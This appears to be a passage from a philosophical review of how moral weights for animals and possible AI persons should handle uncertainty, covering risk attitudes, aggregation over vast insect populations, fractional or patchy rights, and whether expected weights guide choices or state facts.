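The chicken figures in the last two columns correct arithmetic errors in the report that don't affect the ranking. Chickens come first under every attitude because they are numerous and likely to be sentient. Aversion to the worst outcomes widens the shrimp program's lead over the human one, but aversion to wasted effort puts the human program ahead. Both attitudes are forms of caution, so their opposite effects support Żuradzki's request that Birch distinguish them more clearly.

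The credence at which shrimp overtake humans also changes, from 0.04 for a risk-neutral donor to about 0.02 for one who wants to avoid the worst outcomes and 0.2 for one who wants to avoid waste. Since Clatterbuck cites a mean estimate of 0.426 for shrimp, even the donor who wants to avoid waste might help them. Attitudes to risk matter more for animals that are less likely to be sentient. In another of Clatterbuck's examples, a philanthropist moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to insect farms, although she thinks insects have only a 0.01 chance of sentience. Squaring that chance cuts the value of her project by a factor of 100, whereas aversion to the worst outcomes nearly doubles it.

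Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, published by Rethink Priorities, used more detailed models of real and hypothetical charities. Campaigns for cage-free hens averted over ten times as much suffering as the Against Malaria Foundation at almost every level of risk aversion. A hypothetical program to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds did about ten times as much good as the malaria charity under aversion to the worst outcomes. Its advantage probably fell below tenfold for donors who would need a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people to prefer it to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor would need only 1%.

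This lower priority for shrimp doesn't imply a lower moral status. In Duffy's models, mild to moderate aversion to having no impact also at least halved the relative value of a campaign for road safety laws, which had about a 24% chance of success, even though the people the laws would protect certainly matter.

The resulting multipliers can still be identical. A donor who is averse to waste and a risk-neutral donor who gives shrimp a conditional weight of 0.1 would both value the shrimp program at 10,000. If scientists proved that shrimp are sentient, the first donor would raise her figure to 1,000,000, and the second would raise hers to 100,000.

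### Unclear probabilities

Even the credence alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it, which can affect a decision. In Clatterbuck's example, Matt has seen a coin flipped 1,000 times and land heads about half the time. Pat knows nothing about the coin. Both put the chance of heads at 0.5, but Pat might refuse a bet that Matt would accept, because she dislikes relying on a number with so little evidence behind it. Philosophers call this ambiguity aversion.

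One model that Buchak discusses calculates an option's expected value at every probability the chooser takes seriously, then averages the lowest and highest results, with more weight on the lowest. Suppose a donor thinks the chance that shrimp are sentient is between 0.02 and 0.18. The shrimp program's expected benefit is then between 20,000 and 180,000. If she puts a weight of 0.9 on the lower figure and 0.1 on the higher one, she values the program at 36,000, slightly less than the human program's 40,000.

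Clatterbuck concludes that ambiguity aversion favors either helping humans or paying for research on animals such as shrimp. But the case for helping humans depends on considering only the difference the donor makes. If the donor considers the state of the world instead, doing nothing has its lowest expected value at the probability of 0.18, because a higher probability of sentience means more expected suffering. With the same weights, helping the shrimp is worth 164,000 more than doing nothing. Helping them also removes the ambiguity, because in this example it ends any suffering they have.

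Attitudes to risk also affect the value of research. The 80% reliable test is useless to a donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes, because even after a negative result she would value helping the Bs at 1.07 units and helping the human at 1. A donor who wants to avoid waste would help the human by default and switch to the Bs only after a positive result. McAuliffe reaches similar conclusions about research on very numerous animals, but adds that a donor who wants to avoid waste could fund many studies to raise the chance of a breakthrough.

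### Is it reasonable to mind waste?

Clatterbuck discusses an objection by Hilary Greaves and colleagues to aversion to wasted effort. They argue that someone with this aversion cares about causing good things, not just about good things happening, and they give an example of how this can lead her to choose badly.

Suppose that, if we do nothing, a coin flip will leave the world with 10 units of value on heads and 0 on tails. One project would add 10 units either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Another would add nothing on heads and 21 units on tails, for a total of 10 or 21. Both projects give an even chance of 10, but the other possible total is 20 with the first and 21 with the second, so the second offers better prospects for the world. But a donor who squares the probability of making a difference values the first at 10 and the second at 0.25 × 21, or 5.25, so she chooses the first.

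Clatterbuck replies that aversion to waste need not be self-centered. We might object to Jane's donation to insects because it probably does nothing, even though we had no part in it. We might also care how many possible futures an action improves, as well as how much it improves them. This reply rebuts the charge of self-centeredness but doesn't resolve the coin example, because a bystander who reasoned this way would also prefer the project with worse prospects.

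The example doesn't show that it is wrong to favor humans over shrimp. In Clatterbuck's case, helping the humans probably leaves the world with more value than helping the shrimp would, but it risks leaving much less. Neither option is better in the way the second project is, so people can reasonably disagree about which risk to take.

### When the product is enough

If the sizes of the benefits don't depend on the beings' weights, all a risk-neutral chooser who can't learn more needs to know about each being's moral status is its expected weight. The expected value of an option depends only on these expected weights and the sizes of the benefits, so correlations between the beings' weights don't change it. Two such choosers with the same expected weights will therefore rank every option the same way, even if one is thinking of As and the other of Bs.

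The chance to run a test changes this, because the chooser can then pick the best option separately for each result:

- Without the test: the larger of (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0) and 1, which is 2.
- With the test: 0.1 × (the larger of 20 and 1) + 0.9 × (the larger of 0 and 1), which is 2.9.

The second calculation depends on the possible weights as well as their average. Risk aversion also makes the average insufficient, because it changes how much each possible weight contributes to the total.

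The conditions for using only the product are most likely to hold in emergencies. The crew at Shriver's burning research facility has no time for experiments, and might reasonably decide to be risk-neutral. The conditions are less likely to hold for a foundation or government that makes similar decisions every year, because what it learns this year can improve next year's choice. Even a small donor who can't pay for a study can wait for someone else's. We also can't assume risk neutrality, since Buchak argues that several attitudes to risk are rational.

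*AI Wellbeing* (2025) warns that we may never be able to eliminate our uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing. But evidence can be useful without eliminating uncertainty, as the 80% reliable test shows. There would be nothing to gain from a test if no evidence could ever change our credences, but research would still be useful if it could shift them enough to change a decision.

### What should replace the single number

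We can't recover the full distribution of possible weights from the expected weight alone. For research and large, repeated decisions, analysts should therefore keep the distribution and calculate the expected weight from it as needed.

A distribution for several species is hard to specify because it has to cover how their chances of sentience are linked. With 11 species, each either sentient or not, there are 2,048 possible combinations, before considering how much each species would count. Clatterbuck reduced the combinations for humans, chickens and shrimp to three by assuming that humans are sentient and that chickens are sentient if shrimp are. Analysts would have to make many such assumptions with little evidence, and the results could look more precise than they are.

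A distribution also isn't enough to choose an option, because someone still has to decide how to treat risk. Clatterbuck acknowledges the worry that this decision could be as unconstrained as the choice of a weight for each species. A ministry could announce a strong aversion to waste if it wanted to ignore shrimp, or an aversion to the worst outcomes if it wanted to protect them.

A reasonable compromise is to record four things for each kind of being: the credence that it is sentient, its conditional weight, how firmly the evidence supports the credence, and which other beings are probably sentient if and only if it is. The first two are enough to tell an A from a B, and anyone who needs a single number can multiply them. The other two are rougher but still useful. For example, if shrimp and crabs are probably either both sentient or both not, splitting a donation between them is hardly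 safer than giving it all to one.

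## What weights imply for vast numbers of beings and for rights

A small weight multiplied by enough beings can produce a startling total. In their April 2026 review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show this with an argument about insects. It assumes that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain, and that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would have the capacity of 10¹³ humans, about 1,250 times the number of people alive. The well-being of insects might then be our highest ethical priority.

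A millionth is far below Rethink Priorities' median for bees, which is 0.071. If every insect had the bee's weight, insects would count for almost 90 million times as much as humanity. The weight would have to fall to about one in 1.25 billion for their total to equal humanity's. But 10¹³ measures how much insects could feel, and we may not be able to do much about it. If we knew how to help only one insect in 10,000, those insects, at a millionth each, would have the capacity of a billion people, or an eighth of humanity.

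The review gives a parallel argument about AI. Its premises are that beings that can deliberate consciously at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and that AI systems may soon have this ability. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism accept something like the first premise, so rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to protect the priority usually given to humans.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain common principles are correct, humans deserve far less priority than they usually get. One of them is tempted to accept that humans deserve less priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies it. They don't say who holds which view.

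### Ants instead of people

The argument resembles a problem about future populations. Suppose we can create either a million people with a million units of pleasure each or two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people prefer the second population, which has almost twice as much pleasure. But if we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, we eventually get an enormous population with only one unit each. Classical utilitarianism, which tells us to produce the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, prefers this population to the first. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

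*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) replaces the people with ants. If we have to choose between creating a population of humans and a population of ants, and the ants would have more total pleasure, utilitarianism implies that we should create the ants, other things being equal. The review's argument is about which existing beings to help, but in both arguments a large number of individuals can make up for a small amount per individual.

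Sebo's second problem, which he calls "Pascal's bugging" after Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a mugger, concerns beings that probably feel nothing. In Sebo's version, the mugger asks for $10 today and promises to return $20 tomorrow. You should refuse if you think he will probably break his promise. But he keeps raising the offer, and if it grows faster than your trust in him shrinks, the expected return eventually exceeds $10. Similarly, microbes are very unlikely to be sentient, and would have very little welfare if they were, but a large enough number of them would have more expected welfare than all humans. Sebo thinks nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each, are good candidates for such a group.

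An expected weight of a millionth for each insect could lead to either problem, depending on what the millionth measures.

| What the millionth measures | What 10¹⁹ insects add up to, in humans |
|---|---|
| A welfare range or a degree of moral status | 10¹³ for certain |
| A credence in sentience, if all insects are sentient or none is, and each would count as much as a human | A one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁹, and otherwise 0 |

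The expected total is 10¹³ in both rows, but a rule for dealing with tiny chances could change only the second.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory but might partly avoid them in practice. We don't know how to give insects good lives, particularly because many species have huge numbers of young, most of which die early. Humanity's survival may also matter more than anything we could do for insects now, because our descendants could create happy beings far beyond Earth. Sebo finds these reasons plausible but not decisive, since our knowledge and power could grow. In the long run, he expects the best population to consist of many much smaller beings or a few much larger ones, and probably not of beings like us.

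Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Sebo's practical advice is milder than his principles justify. They point out that *The Moral Circle* doesn't explicitly say whether to save a human stranger or ten million ants from a runaway trolley. They also ask why, on his principles, we should assume that humans may meet their own needs first. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they argue, telling people to put themselves first slightly less often is like advising a murderous slave owner to be a little less cruel.

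### Ways out

One response is to treat very small chances as zero. This could exclude microbes, but not insects if their chance of sentience is one in ten, which is well above the cutoff of one in a thousand that Sebo and Long use. The review describes a hypothetical citizens' panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its expected sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, they would still have about a hundred representatives for every human one.

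Rounding down also makes the answer depend on how we divide up the possibilities, a problem that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls partition sensitivity. Suppose there is a one in 500 chance that nematodes are sentient, split evenly among ten rival theories that each have a one in 5,000 chance of being true. Nematodes count if we apply a cutoff of one in a thousand to the total, but not if we apply it to each theory separately.

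Szabo, Such and colleagues make a related proposal about unlikely moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023). In their example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one person in plain danger, and the room on the left has an even chance of containing four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory on which abandoning the visible person is terrible, which scores going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so the robot would go right because of a theory in which it has a credence of only 0.01. Szabo and colleagues suggest ranking options by a weighted median, which would send the robot left, or by a mean that leaves out extreme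 scores.

Using the median weight would also keep an unlikely theory about microbes from dominating a budget, but it can discard likely theories too. A donor using the median, with a credence of 0.51 that insects count for nothing and 0.49 that they count for a millionth, would give them a weight of zero.

Another response is to deny that enough small harms always outweigh a large one. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could justify letting someone die. If an insect's worst pain is a millionth as bad as a human's, perhaps no number of insect pains could outweigh a human's agony either. The main objection is the same chain of small steps that threatens lexical priority, here running from slight pain to agony.

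Risk makes this view harder to apply. If a human death outweighs any number of insect pains, a one-in-a-billion chance of a human death seems to outweigh them too. We could then never take the slightest risk with a human life for the sake of insects. To avoid this, a person who limits aggregation may also need to round very small chances down to zero, which has its own problems.

Some philosophers doubt that any theory can avoid conclusions of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that theories that avoid Parfit's result tend to have equally counterintuitive results. Spears (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, offers a proof that every plausible way of ranking populations implies some version of Parfit's result. If so, we can't choose between theories by asking which one avoids it. But the proof is about ranking populations, so it doesn't follow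 that we should put insects ahead of existing people when we spend money.

We might also favor humans because of our relationships with them, or because we have to look after ourselves before we can help others. These are good reasons to help a neighbor before a distant insect. They are weaker when we must choose whether to save a stranger from another country or two ants in our own garden from a trolley. They would also have to be very strong to preserve humanity's overall priority. Even if an insect has only a millionth of our capacity, we would have to count each human interest about 1,250 times for humanity's total to equal that of all insects.

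People who appeal instead to our superior minds face the review's question about AI. If intelligence and emotional depth put us above insects, a machine with much more of both might rank above us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that humans alone have passed the one threshold that matters. That claim might still be true, but people who defend it need a reason that doesn't depend on who benefits.

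The last option is to accept the conclusion. Huemer (2008) defends Parfit's original version, arguing that the case against it rests on an intuition that several factors may distort. Sebo likewise expects self-interest, speciesism and trouble with large numbers to make the insect version seem worse than it is. This is a good reason to distrust our first reaction, but accepting the conclusion also means trusting a tiny figure that nobody can measure. If each insect has a ten-billionth of a human's capacity instead of a millionth, all insects together count for only an eighth as much as humanity. Accepting the conclusion would also require a great deal of us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether people might become janitors on a planet covered with server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds.

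### What a refusal refutes

Suppose an analyst gives insects a weight of one millionth but thinks it would be absurd to prioritize them over people. What she has to give up depends on what she meant by the weight.

On the claim reading, the weight is a claim about how much an insect matters. If each insect matters a millionth as much as a human and importance adds up, 10¹⁹ insects matter more than all of humanity. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to revise the weight or reject the theory that importance adds up. Revising the weight without new evidence is awkward, because they would be choosing a figure below one in 1.25 billion just to avoid the conclusion.

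On the tool reading, she has said only that multiplying by a millionth is a good way to compare options. She can refuse to use the method for certain choices, as an engineer stops using a formula outside the range in which it works. If she refuses, she has to give up the idea that the method works everywhere, but she doesn't have to change her mind about any insect.

But she has this freedom only when the small weight comes from doubt. If she is certain that insects are sentient and that each has a millionth of a human's capacity, her expected weight is also her view of how much an insect's interests count. She would still hold that view if she stopped using the tool, so she would have the same problem as someone who accepts the claim reading.

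Where doubt does play a part, an unwelcome answer isn't enough to justify restricting the use of expected weights. Multiplying by them assumes that value adds up and that the chooser is neutral about risk, and she may have independent reasons to reject either assumption. It also requires credences that are reliable enough to multiply. A credence of one in a billion that microbes are sentient is little more than a guess, and multiplying it by an enormous population doesn't make the result any more reliable. That is a reason not to use expected weights in such cases, whichever beings would benefit.

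We can test her sincerity by applying the restriction to a case in which it hurts humans. Sebo points out that Pascal's bugging has the same arithmetic as a tiny chance of creating an enormous number of happy people in the far future. The tiny chance is that existing microbes are sentient in the first case, and that sentient people will come to exist in the second. If she ignores the microbes because the chance is so small, she should also ignore an equally small chance of creating those people.

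A simple cap on the total would fail for a different reason. Suppose she decides that insects together can never count for more than humanity. If each insect counts for a millionth of a human, they reach the cap at 8 × 10¹⁵ insects, fewer than a thousandth of those alive. Harming any insects beyond that number would make no difference, although they would feel just as much as the others.

A restriction based on poor evidence is therefore easier to defend than one based on the size of the answer. It helps more with microbes than with insects, because scientists have found real evidence of sentience in some insects. Anyone who still wants to give humans priority needs to dispute one of the argument's premises.

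### Rights for a being that may be a person

Rights raise a further difficulty because they don't divide as easily as money. We can give insects half as much funding as chickens, but it is hard to say what half a right to life would be.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers AI systems that might be persons, meaning the moral equals of humans. A system has debatable personhood if it is reasonable to think it is a person and also reasonable to think it falls far short. He imagines a robot that claims to have a rich emotional life and may be as conscious as we are or no more conscious than a toaster. Someone who knew more might find the answer clear, so the robot need not be a borderline case.

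If such systems are persons and we deny them full rights, we may enslave and kill persons by the millions. But granting full rights to systems that are not persons may lead us to sacrifice real people for machines. In a fire, for example, we would have to save six robots instead of five humans. Full rights would also make it harder to keep AI safe, because switching off a dangerous system could count as killing a person, and secretly testing it in a simulated world could violate its privacy.

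The obvious compromise is to weight a being's rights by our credence that it is a person. If we are 15% confident that the robots are persons, we would save five humans over six robots, but a hundred robots over five humans. In the later post *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel applies the idea to a system called Billy, who might get 15% of a vote and pay an 85% income tax. People who harmed Billy might face 15% of the usual penalty.

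Schwitzgebel rejects the compromise. If Billy is a person, he is badly oppressed under it, and if he isn't, enough systems like him could still swing an election or lead to human deaths. Some fractional rights would also fail to protect him. A $300 fine for stealing $100 may deter thieves, but if the fine for stealing from Billy were 15% of that, or $45, a thief would profit even if always caught.

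Suppose we are instead 50% confident that a system is a person. Whether it is best to give it half a vote depends on how bad we think different errors are. Let 1 be the badness of giving a person no vote, and assume that giving a non-person a full vote is equally bad. With half a vote, we would be wrong by half a vote in either case. The table shows the expected badness of each policy.

| How bad errors are | No vote | Half a vote | Full vote |
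|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their size | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to the square of their size | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Equally bad at any size | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Half a vote is the best policy only in the second row, where large errors are disproportionately bad. The third row may fit equality better, since a citizen with half a vote is already a second-class citizen. In that row, half a vote is the worst policy because it is certain to be wrong. Votes needn't be proportional to credences even in the first row, where errors are bad in proportion to their size. At a credence of 0.15, giving no vote has an expected badness of 0.15, while giving 15% of a vote has an expected badness of 0.255.

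A lottery could give each system an even chance of a full vote. Every system would end up with a full vote or none, so the expected badness would be 0.5 in every row. If the systems share a design and are therefore all persons or all not, the lottery is also sure to treat half of them wrongly. Lotteries are a fair way to distribute something scarce, such as a donated kidney, among people with equal claims to it. Votes aren't scarce, and we don't know whether these systems have any claim to one.

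Whether to grant a full right depends on how bad it would be to wrongly deny it compared with wrongly granting it. At a credence of 0.5, we should grant the right if wrongly denying it is worse. At a credence of 0.15, wrongly denying it would have to be more than 5.7 times as bad. The ratio will differ from right to right. Protection against torture usually burdens other people little, and a person without it could suffer terribly. Giving a vote to a system that can be easily copied could let whoever makes the most copies decide an election. The credence would then help us decide which rights to grant in full, instead of setting the size of each right.

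This comes close to what Schwitzgebel calls patchy rights. A debatable person might have full rights to speech, travel and protection from assault and murder, but no right to vote or reproduce. He thinks this may be the best option if debatable persons exist, but any who turned out to be persons would still be second-class citizens. He would rather avoid the problem, and with the philosopher Mara Garza he has proposed that we not create AI systems when it is unclear whether they deserve humanlike moral consideration. He admits that this could block valuable technology, that companies and governments around the world would have to cooperate, and that the systems we never made might have had wonderful lives.

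### A one-in-ten chance of torturing someone

Some people will object that rights exist to block this kind of weighing. A case in *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, helps test what a right requires when we doubt that anyone holds it. In it, you are watching a video of someone in a room, and you can win ten dollars by pressing a button that will torture them. You think there is a 10% chance that this is a real person and a 90% chance that it is a robotic dummy built to jerk convincingly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think pressing the button is clearly wrong. They also think it would be reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some existing AI systems have wellbeing.

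Pressing the button has an expected harm of a tenth of a torture, which is far worse than losing ten dollars. But it can't wrong anyone by a tenth. If the person is real, you torture them for ten dollars, and their complaint is as strong as any torture victim's. If it is a dummy, nobody has a complaint, although you were just as reckless. A second button that is certain to cause a real person pain a tenth as bad has the same expected harm, but pressing it is certain to wrong someone.

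The case is easy because the prize is tiny, so both an expected value calculation and a strict rule against torture count against pressing. If pressing would instead spare five people, all certainly real, the same torture, the expected value calculation would favor pressing, even if the person in the video were certainly real. A strict rule forbids torturing one person to spare five, but its defender still has to say what to do when the chance of a real victim is only 10%.

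If she forbids every chance of torturing someone, however small, she must also forbid ordinary activities that carry a tiny risk of it. If she allows chances below one in a thousand, she allows a button with a one-in-2,000 chance of torturing someone. Pressing 2,000 such buttons, with independent risks, has about a 63% chance of torturing at least one person. She could limit the total risk over a series of choices, but then whether a particular press is permissible depends on how many other buttons she counts. Strict rights therefore have a version of the problem with rounding down small chances. The fraction measures expected harm well, but it doesn't determine how much harm we may risk doing to one person for the benefit of others.

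### Status that varies from right to right

The full rights dilemma is about whether a being is a person with all of a person's rights. In *How Much Moral Status Could Artificial Intelligence Ever Achieve?*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2021) suggest that an entity's degree of moral status can depend on the moral reason at issue, the circumstances and the purpose of asking. An AI system that made long-term plans but felt nothing might have a strong claim to be left alone and no claim to be spared pain. A mouse might have the opposite profile. Averaging each profile into a single number could give the system and the mouse the same status, and we couldn't work out from that number how to treat either.

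Sebo describes a similar pluralism, in which sentient beings have rights connected with their experiences and rational beings have rights connected with their agency. This view could produce the same list of rights as Schwitzgebel's patchy compromise, but for a different reason. The compromise grants only some rights because we are unsure of a being's status, so if we learned that Billy was fully the equal of a human, we would have to grant him the rest. If status itself varies from right to right, an uneven list could still be correct even if we knew everything about him. For example, one reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that a being made of software might care little about bodily safety but need a right to occasional access to hardware.

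An analyst using this proposal would still need one credence that the system feels pain, another that it has plans of its own, and a view about how strong a claim each would support. Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer expect their approach to settle some debates about AI but not all.

*Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out that theories of individual rights need stable persons whom we can count, and that some AI systems might divide and merge at will. This problem would remain even if we knew exactly which rights a system had. Schwitzgebel imagines a system that splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and recombines on Wednesday. If each copy gets a vote, the system can win an election by dividing at the right time. Even at half a vote each, the copies would have 500 votes. If the copies have to share a single vote, those that want to go on living separately will have almost no say.

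## Whether the number guides choice or states a fact

Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.2 that crabs are sentient and would give them a weight of 0.5 if they were. Her expected weight for crabs is then 0.1. Whether this 0.1 is only a guide to her choices (the tool reading) or a measure of how much a crab matters (the claim reading) depends on the distinction between what is right given the facts and what is right given someone's evidence.

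The philosopher Frank Jackson illustrated the difference with the example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* scores a cure at 100, relief at 90 and death at −100, which gives drug A an expected value of 90 and each of the others 0. Jill ought to prescribe the cure given the facts, but drug A given her evidence, even though she is certain that drug A isn't the best drug for him.

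The restaurant that boils 1,000 lobsters a year could face a choice like Jill's. Stunning them would prevent 2,000 units of pain if they are sentient, and would make people 500 units worse off. Suppose another method would prevent 1,200 units of pain and make people 100 units worse off. The table compares each option with doing nothing, assuming that equal pains count equally.

| Option | If lobsters are sentient | If they are not | Expected value at a credence of 0.2 |
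|---|---|---|---|
| Stun them | 1,500 | −500 | −100 |
| Use the cheaper method | 1,100 | −100 | 140 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given its evidence, the restaurant should use the cheaper method. But it can be certain that this is wrong given the facts, because it should stun the lobsters if they are sentient and do nothing if they aren't. The cheaper method would be right given the facts only if a lobster's pain counted between about 0.08 and 0.5 times as much as an equal human pain. The expected weight of 0.2 leads to the right choice on the evidence, even though a lobster's pain can't actually have that weight on these assumptions.

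### Four tests

The first test is whether a crab's moral weight rises when a study is published. Suppose a journal publishes strong evidence on Monday that crabs feel pain, and the analyst reads it on Friday. Her credence that they feel pain rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the expected weight she gives a crab rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The weight rises on Friday if it depends on her beliefs, or on Monday if it depends on the evidence she could easily have found. Either date makes sense for a number that guides her choices. But if the number measured how much a crab matters, the study would have tripled that amount without changing anything about the crab.

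The analyst thinks the crab's actual weight is either 0 or 0.5, so she can't believe that it is 0.3. This counts against one possible defense of the claim reading, that the crab's importance never changed and 0.3 is a better estimate of it.

Second, people with different evidence may be right to use different weights. Ana has read the study and gives a crab a weight of 0.3, while Ben hasn't heard of it and uses 0.1. Each may be using the right weight for choices based on their own evidence, but a crab can't matter both three tenths and one tenth as much as a human. Ben should still change his figure if Ana shows him the study, and if he asks her for advice before then, she should base it on her own figure.

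The third test is whether a well-formed weight can turn out to be mistaken. If scientists prove that crabs are sentient, the analyst's 0.1 was too low as a claim about crabs, but it may still have been the right figure to use at the time. Similarly, Jill made no mistake in prescribing drug A, even if she later learns that drug B was the cure. If she had guessed and prescribed drug B, she would have been reckless, even if it worked. An analyst who ignored the evidence and picked 0.5 could likewise turn out to be closer to the truth, but would still have been reckless.

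Her weight could still be wrong if she overlooked a study or multiplied incorrectly. Even if she was careful, the conditional weight of 0.5 could be wrong, because it is a claim about how much a sentient crab's interests count. Her choice can be right relative to her evidence even though she doesn't know whether crabs are sentient, but philosophers disagree about whether it can also be right in this sense if it rests on a moral mistake.

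The last test is whether the weight explains why harming a crab is wrong. If crabs feel pain, boiling one alive is wrong because of what it feels, and the crab would feel the same pain even if nobody had ever suspected that crabs were sentient. The expected weight instead explains why a cook who gives the matter no thought is reckless, even if the crab feels nothing.

The risk itself can wrong a crab only if the crab has rights or interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers might say that recklessly endangering someone violates that person's rights even if no harm results. Someone might object that the same is true of crabs, but if crabs feel nothing and have no other interests, nobody can wrong them this way.

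A degree of moral status, in Kagan's sense, gives different results on each test.

| Test | Expected weight | Degree of moral status |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rise when a study appears? | Yes, if the study raises the credence | No, although our estimate of it may |
| Can people with different evidence both be right about it? | Yes, each for their own choices | No, if their figures differ |
| Can a carefully formed figure be mistaken? | Not because the being later turns out to be sentient | Yes |
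| Does it explain why harm is wrong? | It explains why taking the risk is reckless | It helps explain how strong the reason against the harm is |

These results favor the tool reading, but the claim reading has a more ambitious defense. Some philosophers think that "ought" has only one sense, and on one version of this view, what we ought to do always depends on the evidence. If a being's moral status consists in the treatment others owe it, as Delon holds, status might depend on evidence too. The crab would then have gained status when the study appeared, because our obligations changed.

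This argument fails under DeGrazia's definition, which requires our obligations to rest on the being's interests. If crabs feel nothing, our duty to be careful with them rests only on our evidence, and if they are sentient, they had interests before anyone studied them. The argument does show that an expected weight can be correct or incorrect, in an ordinary sense, about how someone with particular evidence should choose. But that is a fact about the person's situation, not about the crab.

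### What gives a being status and how we detect it

Because sentience is hard to detect, some writers want to base moral status on something easier to observe. John Danaher proposes that we accept that a robot has moral status if it behaves roughly like beings we already think have it. Henry Shevlin looks for shared psychological capacities, and Marian Dawkins judges animal welfare by health and satisfied preferences. Dung (2022) argues in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status Is Flawed* that our doubts about detecting sentience give us no reason to adopt any of these alternatives.

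Dung distinguishes the ground of moral status, which gives a being its status, from a criterion, which we use to identify beings that have it. For example, being H₂O makes something water, but people usually recognize water because it is clear and has no taste or smell. Dung uses "sentience" for the capacity for any conscious experience, including experiences that feel neither good nor bad. Suppose sentience is the ground of moral status, and someone who thinks it can't be detected proposes humanlike behavior as the criterion. If humanlike behavior reliably accompanies sentience, then sentience can be detected after all. If it doesn't, it can't reliably identify beings with moral status. Dung concludes that if science really couldn't detect sentience, the rational response would be to despair, not to choose another criterion.

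This dilemma works against anyone who accepts that sentience is the ground of moral status and wants to bypass it, but it has less force against people who are unsure what the ground is. Shevlin gives this uncertainty as a further reason for his proposal, and Dung accepts that it would support a criterion that doesn't refer only to sentience. The dilemma also allows only for signs that are either reliable or useless, but a sign that is right 70% of the time could still change a decision.

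But Dung doesn't think we need perfect signs. He considers a future AI system with flexible language use and general intelligence more likely to be conscious than a 1990 chess program, though we can't be certain about either. Like Shriver, he recommends using a precautionary rule to decide which beings the law should cover, then using probabilities to decide how much weight to give their interests. He can also hold that sentience determines moral status, because he uses the probabilities to guide choices, not to measure a being's status.

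### If there is no fact about whether a crab is sentient

All of this assumes that crabs either are or aren't sentient. Some philosophers think that for many animals there is no fact of the matter, so a credence of 0.3 can't express uncertainty about one.

One argument begins with materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of physical processes. If materialism is true, the word "conscious" must refer to some physical or functional property that people have when they call themselves conscious. Suppose this property is the broadcasting of information throughout the brain. Rabbits have something similar but not identical, and how we use the word may not settle whether it is similar enough. Peter Carruthers concludes in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals have conscious experiences of this kind.

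The philosopher David Papineau raised a related problem in 2002. In human brains, particular kinds of nerve cells broadcast information. "Conscious" could therefore refer to the broadcasting, whatever carries it out, or to the activity of those cells. The two always occur together in humans, so we can't tell from our experience or our use of the word which one it refers to. But a bird or a computer could broadcast information without those kinds of cells. Birch's *Materialism and the moral status of animals* argues that, on one popular form of materialism, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the word is radically indeterminate in this way, which would leave it unsettled whether many birds, fish and insects are conscious.

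Suppose the people of an island call a certain bird a "tillet," and every tillet they have seen is red and can swim. Then they find red birds that can't swim. They can learn everything about the new birds and still have no answer to whether the birds are tillets, because nobody ever had to decide whether the word meant the color or the ability. If "conscious" works like this, a complete science of crabs might not settle whether crabs are conscious.

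Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, sets out how this could threaten the moral importance of sentience:

1. For a wide range of beings, it is indeterminate whether they are sentient.
2. If so, and if sentience determines moral status, then it is indeterminate whether these beings have moral status.
3. But moral status isn't indeterminate for a wide range of beings.

It follows that sentience doesn't determine moral status. The third premise is plausible because our obligations depend on which beings have status. If there were no fact about whether most animals have it, we could settle many of our duties by deciding how to use a word.

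Dung rejects the first premise. He points out that Papineau's kind of argument needs a form of materialism on which we can learn little or nothing about the physical nature of consciousness from our concept of it. On a rival form, the concept includes ideas about how conscious beings work. One such idea is that people who report seeing something are usually conscious of it, and another is that a machine that merely looks up every response in a table isn't conscious. These ideas help determine what the word "consciousness" refers to, just as "clear liquid with no taste" helps pick out water. Borderline cases would remain, but Dung expects few.

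He doesn't think a few borderline cases are a problem, because morality has them anyway. Suppose you ought to give $10 a month to charity but have no obligation to give $1 million. If we raise the amount one cent at a time, it is hard to believe that a single cent ends the obligation, so for some amounts there may be no fact about whether you ought to give them. Any other physical basis for moral status, such as preferences or rationality, would also have borderline cases.

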